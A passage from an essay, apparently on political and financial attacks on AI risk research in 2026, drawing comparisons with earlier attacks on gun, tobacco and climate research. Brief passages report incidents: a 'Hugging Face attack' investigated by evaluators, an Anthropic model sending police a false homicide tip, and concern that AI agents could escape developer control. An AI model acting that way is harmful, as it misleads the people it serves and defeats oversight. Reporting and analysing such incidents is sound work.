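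A second charge is regulatory capture, the idea that large AI companies promote fear to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to AI safety, replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies running such a campaign wouldn't discourage their own employees from talking about the danger. OpenAI's subpoenas are also hard to reconcile with the idea that it is working with the safety groups. A large company might still welcome a rule it can easily meet, but that depends on the rule, and a sincere researcher could have proposed it.

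The third complaint is that researchers present advocacy as expertise. It predates the Trump administration's campaign. In 2023 the science committee wrote a letter objecting to claims without evidence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI nonprofit, said of the letter that Congress was noticing "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language". The criticism is fair when applied to forecasts of extinction, which nobody can test. It applies much less to a report on what a particular group of AI agents did in July, because other investigators can check the report against the records.

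Some on the left also object. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the movement because it justified their wealth and power. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit".

The movement's leaders have mostly responded by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years (AFP, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). This corrects the memo's caricature but does not address the concentration of funding, because a small part of a very large fortune can still dominate a small research field. More public funding would help,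 but the government's center has only $10 million a year and publishes nothing.

### Who spread the attacks

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to trace the origin of the online campaign. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claims that EA is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". Another was criticism of METR, so the campaign also targeted a research group by name. All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

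Johnston found that much of the material came from accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups that the AI industry supports, such as Leading the Future. He also found many posts by people with no known industry ties, and some by left-wing critics who think AI companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products.

Johnston has a stake in the answer because he belongs to the side under attack and founded The Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier. He searched for accounts that were pushing the attacks, so his sample can't show how they compare with everyone else posting about AI, or whether safety groups were coordinating their own posts. Everyone was reacting to the same news that week, so there would have been a burst of similar tweets even if nobody had organised it. The Stanford Review made the same mistake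 from the other side when it treated good timing and shared connections as proof of a plan. Johnston's evidence does show that people with money at stake helped spread the attacks.

### Polls and inquiries into the companies

The campaign does not seem to have persuaded the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll from September in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that 64 per cent thought AI could threaten humanity's survival and that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action. But Shor found that voters ranked AI only 22nd in importance among 39 issues, which makes their concern easier for politicians to ignore.

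Most of the official inquiries in 2026 concerned the AI companies. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). California's attorney general, a Democrat, subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission, which Trump's appointees run, opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's president and Apollo Research's chief executive appeared as expert witnesses at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz called the hearing "extremely bipartisan" and singled out Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, for bringing up the Hugging Face attack. By contrast, Jim Jordan's congressional committee treated misinformation researchers as suspects.

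The White House has not softened in the same way, though it now acknowledges that the risks need study. Trump has asked his council of science and technology advisers, which includes Sacks, for a report on them. The Associated Press reports that the director of national intelligence leads the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which also involves Emil Michael.

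## What the precedents suggest for AI risk research

Losing $2.6 million a year drove the CDC out of gun research, but a budget cut would do little to AI risk research because the federal government funds so little of it. Congress last gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement and $10 million for the AI testing center, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The largest private funder expects to commit a hundred times the center's budget to AI safety in 2026.

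### Which of the old methods would still work

The administration can silence the center without changing its budget. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Private groups could repeat the center's tests only if AI companies let them.

An investigation of funders would be more dangerous, because the executive branch can investigate foundations, whereas the Reece Committee could do little more than embarrass them. In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported a plan to reorganise the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) so that its criminal investigators could pursue left-leaning groups. In Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*, a retired IRS fraud lawyer advises all tax-exempt organisations to prepare as if they could face criminal charges. *Silenced, Sidelined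 and Under Threat* (2026), a partisan report by House Administration Committee Democrats, raises the same concern and also criticises a proposed rule tying federal grants to the administration's priorities.

A charity can lose donations before any wrongdoing is proved. In *If Federal Courts Don’t Trust Trump’s DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?*, Rush, Marks and Schulkin (2026) criticise the large online giving platforms that suspended donations to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, while the Justice Department was pursuing it. AI company employees often give through similar intermediaries, which could also drop a controversial recipient to avoid trouble.

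A hostile congressional inquiry is less likely after Republicans lose their committee chairmanships in January 2027, but the president keeps control of the IRS and the Justice Department. Democrats may not be friendly either. A former Biden official quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* said people on the left in Washington think effective altruists "are the devil".

The tobacco industry's method would also work well against AI risk research. Trump's "gold standard science" order directs agencies to rely on reproducible research, and outsiders often can't reproduce a test of an AI model that its developer has not released or has already replaced. Researchers also don't yet have a standard testing procedure. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* cites the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as saying that older tests checked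 only whether an AI agent reached the right result, such as a booked flight, and missed errors along the way. An official who wanted to ignore a worrying result could correctly call it irreproducible.

Public records laws do not cover private nonprofits, where many AI risk researchers work, but these researchers' messages can become public in other ways. OpenAI has already demanded some of them in a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Those documents may include correspondence with outside evaluators. Other material is already public, because AI researchers have spent years discussing their ideas on websites that anyone can search, whereas the East Anglia emails had to be stolen. The Stanford Review's *How Effective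 Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* relies partly on researchers' accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, some of them opened in 2014.

Visa bans could also harm AI risk research, since its researchers often move between Britain and California. A policy against noncitizens who want to slow AI down would probably be viewpoint discrimination, like the policy Judge Boasberg suspended. But misinformation researchers waited 14 months for that ruling.

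In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction risk from AI and posted in an online chat run by PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack. But the attorney general had broadened the government's approach to domestic terrorism in December 2025, and after another attack officials could investigate groups that had only published warnings about extinction risk. The earlier cases have no close parallel to this danger.

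### A few donors with similar investments

The table gives the six largest funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are partly guesses and may count some money twice.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor |
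| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early Anthropic investor |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |

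Some of the 2025 figures look a little high. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its AI safety total at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, only 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI.

Coefficient's share of the total, counting the smaller funders in the bulletin, falls from over 70 per cent in 2025 to about 56 per cent in 2026. Funding is becoming less concentrated, but much of the new money comes from a single industry, AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many of the company's employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares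 until spring 2027. A fall in AI share prices could therefore reduce several donors' giving at once. A government-ordered slowdown in AI development, which some researchers want, might cause such a fall.

Large grants also leave some groups dependent on one donor. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. Coefficient's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient's trustees became afraid to fund this work, as Rockefeller's may have with Kinsey's, few other donors could replace grants of that size.

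Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it, and Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety. The Cox Committee wanted foundations to screen scholars meticulously, and a hostile committee would question how much anyone could check in 12 days, though speed may be sensible when the technology changes every few months.

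### Access, salaries and campaigning

AI risk researchers need access to AI companies' models, as misinformation researchers need data from social media platforms. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to examine the Hugging Face attack, but it could refuse them access next time, as Meta closed CrowdTangle. AI companies also compete with the nonprofits for staff. Partly for this reason, Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries, so the nonprofits' costs rise with the industry's pay.

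Bass (2026), in a post on X that he calls an audit of Anthropic's finances, claims that METR's funders depend on Anthropic shares that grew from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". His figures need independent checking, but Moskovitz and Tuna did invest early, and they moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. A nonprofit holding the shares would still have more to give if Anthropic did well. This shared financial interest is a weaker tie than a payroll, and Bass's charge needs evidence that the interest changed a result. The Hugging Face report can't settle whether METR is independent of Anthropic, because it was about Anthropic's main rival. An equally thorough investigation of Anthropic would be a better test.

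Donors now fund journalism as well as research and campaigns. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Even if the journalists have complete editorial freedom, critics will discount a story about a dangerous model when donors from the same circle paid for both the test and the article.

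Forecasts are the weakest part of AI risk research. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Such a survey measures only what experts believe, whereas Arthur Kellermann could count homicides and the EPA could compare lung cancer rates.

### What protects the field

Documented incidents are the best protection against political attacks, because officials can investigate them without accepting any forecast. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, Engadget reports, and Anthropic admitted that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. But incidents protect findings better than institutions, since the government's testing center stopped publishing during a year with many incidents.

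Public concern also helps, though less than the polls suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and another showing that the issue's importance to voters had grown as much in a week as in the previous year. After the Sandy Hook shooting, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but Congress did not require them. Support for regulating AI companies also may not extend to the nonprofits that study them.

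Government institutes abroad can keep testing models if the US government stops. Britain's institute is much better funded than the American center, and Congress can't cut its budget. However, it relies on American companies for access to their models, and the administration could discourage them from cooperating. The State Department's visa ban on a former EU commissioner shows that foreign officials can also be pressured.

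AI companies have asked for some scrutiny. OpenAI wanted more money and support for the American testing center, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. Cigarette makers, by contrast, did not lobby for a larger EPA. Whether this protects researchers depends on whether people believe the companies.

### An industry that warns about itself

The comparison with tobacco is weakest here. Cigarette companies denied that secondhand smoke was harmful, so researchers and the industry were clearly on opposite sides. Some AI companies say their own products could be catastrophic, which makes it easy to accuse independent researchers of doing the companies' marketing.

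*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives two good reasons to doubt that AI companies invented the danger. Many of the worried experts have no stake in the companies, including most of the researchers in the 2024 survey and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Dario Amodei was also discussing the risk in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Alexander is close to the AI safety movement, but the transcript of the 2013 discussion is public. His evidence shows that the worry is sincere, but not that it is correct.

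Part of the industry does behave more like the tobacco companies. Leading the Future, an industry-backed group, says it has raised $140 million to oppose candidates who favour strict regulation. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer compared effective altruism to Marxism and that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft are promoting a more hopeful message about AI.

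Ozone depletion may be a better comparison than tobacco. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, began supporting international limits in 1986, and critics suspected that it wanted to sell substitutes. It may have, but the chemicals were still destroying ozone. A company's motives are a reason to scrutinize the rules it prefers, but they are little evidence of the size of the risk.

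### Climate as a history of failed alarms

Researchers under attack often cite Michael Mann's case as a warning, but their critics draw the opposite lesson from climate science. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* argues that the disasters climate activists predicted did not happen on the dates they gave, and that some of the same people now warn about AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, for example, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to The Dossier, neither warning can be disproved, because supporters treat any disaster as proof and say it is only delayed if it doesn't happen.

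This is a poor account of climate science because it judges the field by its most extreme predictions. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 published projections of global temperature with later measurements. Ten matched, and 14 did after the team corrected for emissions and other influences that the modellers could not have known. On AI, the Dossier relies mostly on evidence about jobs. Researchers at Yale and Anthropic have found that AI has had little effect on unemployment so far. That is a good answer to politicians who say mass layoffs have begun, but it doesn't show whether an AI agent will escape its developer's control.

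Still, the complaint that AI risk claims are unfalsifiable is partly fair. Climate scientists could point to temperature projections that matched the measurements, but AI risk researchers have no comparable record for their most serious claims. They could start building one by publishing forecasts of smaller events with specific dates, such as when a model will first complete a particular kind of cyberattack without help.

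### What researchers and funders could do

The easiest precaution is to keep research apart from advocacy. The newsletter that urged readers to picket gun manufacturers was the best evidence against the CDC's program, and reporting posts to platforms made the Election Integrity Partnership much easier to attack than a psychology laboratory. An AI testing group could leave the drafting of bills and open letters to organisations with different staff and, preferably, different donors. The people who understand a danger best would then say less about what to do. Separation would also protect researchers only partly, since the NSF ended grants for misinformation researchers who had never reported a post.

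Gun research survived on varied funding from California, foundations and researchers' own pockets. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has partly diversified its funding. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its main backers in 2025 included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, a Georgetown University policy center and a fund supported by AI companies. Applying to several funders takes time, and the industry-backed fund gives critics another connection to criticize. A better mix would include donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI, even if they give less.

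Coefficient also wants more donors, and its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* acknowledges that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, is poorly placed to support some organisations. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors across all its causes in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. But donors who follow Coefficient's advice don't add an independent judgement about whom to fund.

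Phil Jones's request to delete emails did him lasting harm, so research groups should agree on what to keep before anyone asks for it. The Mondaq article recommends a written retention policy and a master log of records. For AI testing, the log should also include the exact model version, the instructions it received, and the company's comments on drafts. Outsiders could use the Election Integrity Partnership's ticket data to check how many posts it had flagged, and METR could answer Bass in the same way. But an opponent can subpoena whatever a group keeps. A group can routinely discard trivial messages, but must stop once it expects a lawsuit or an investigation.

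The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund has found that legal help is most useful before a demand arrives. Its entire spending in 2024 was about 0.04 per cent of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. A similar service for AI researchers would need to be larger, because it would have to deal with tax and immigration law as well as subpoenas, but it would still be cheap. It might also negotiate group insurance for organisations like The Midas Project, whose founder says that insurers refused to cover it after OpenAI's subpoena. The main drawback would be a loss of candour, since lawyers tend to advise clients to write less down and say less in public.

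Allies in both parties are harder to find. Sherwood Boehlert was able to help climate scientists, and Ralph Regula sex researchers, because both men held power in the party that was attacking those fields. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, could do the same for AI. In June 2026 the House science committee approved his bill to write the testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make it harder for the administration to close or redesign the center on its own. But The Stanford Review reports that Anthropic is the top contributor to Obernolte's campaign, so opponents can say his support was bought. Researchers would do better to find some allies who take no money from AI companies.

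Transformer recommends a broader movement that also addresses job losses and surveillance. This could win more voters, but those issues currently appeal more to the left, and climate research became harder to defend once people associated it with one party. The compromises needed to keep Republican support may also be unpleasant. Mark Rosenberg accepted that the Dickey Amendment would remain in exchange for new gun research money, and AI researchers might have to accept a center that studies cyberattacks and weapons but says little about loss of control.

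### Signs that the comparison is wrong

All this advice assumes that AI risk research will go the way of the earlier fields. Several developments would count against that:

- Officials keep investigating the companies, and by the end of 2028 no research group has lost its tax exemption, its staff's visas or a federal grant because of its subject. The attacks of September 2026 would then look like a passing quarrel with Anthropic.
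- The testing center starts publishing again, including results that embarrass the White House or a large company.
- A survey like Joanna Kempner's finds that few AI risk researchers have changed their wording or dropped projects. It would need to include students and people who have left, whom Kempner could not reach.
- Internal company files show executives privately dismissing the dangers they warn about in public. The tobacco files exposed companies that knew more about the harm than they admitted, and these would expose the reverse. Researchers who had relied on the companies' warnings would have to start again from independent evidence.
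- Models become much more capable for several years while serious incidents become rarer, without better safeguards to explain it. Critics could then reasonably say that the field had overestimated the risk, and a cut in its funding would not by itself be evidence of political targeting.
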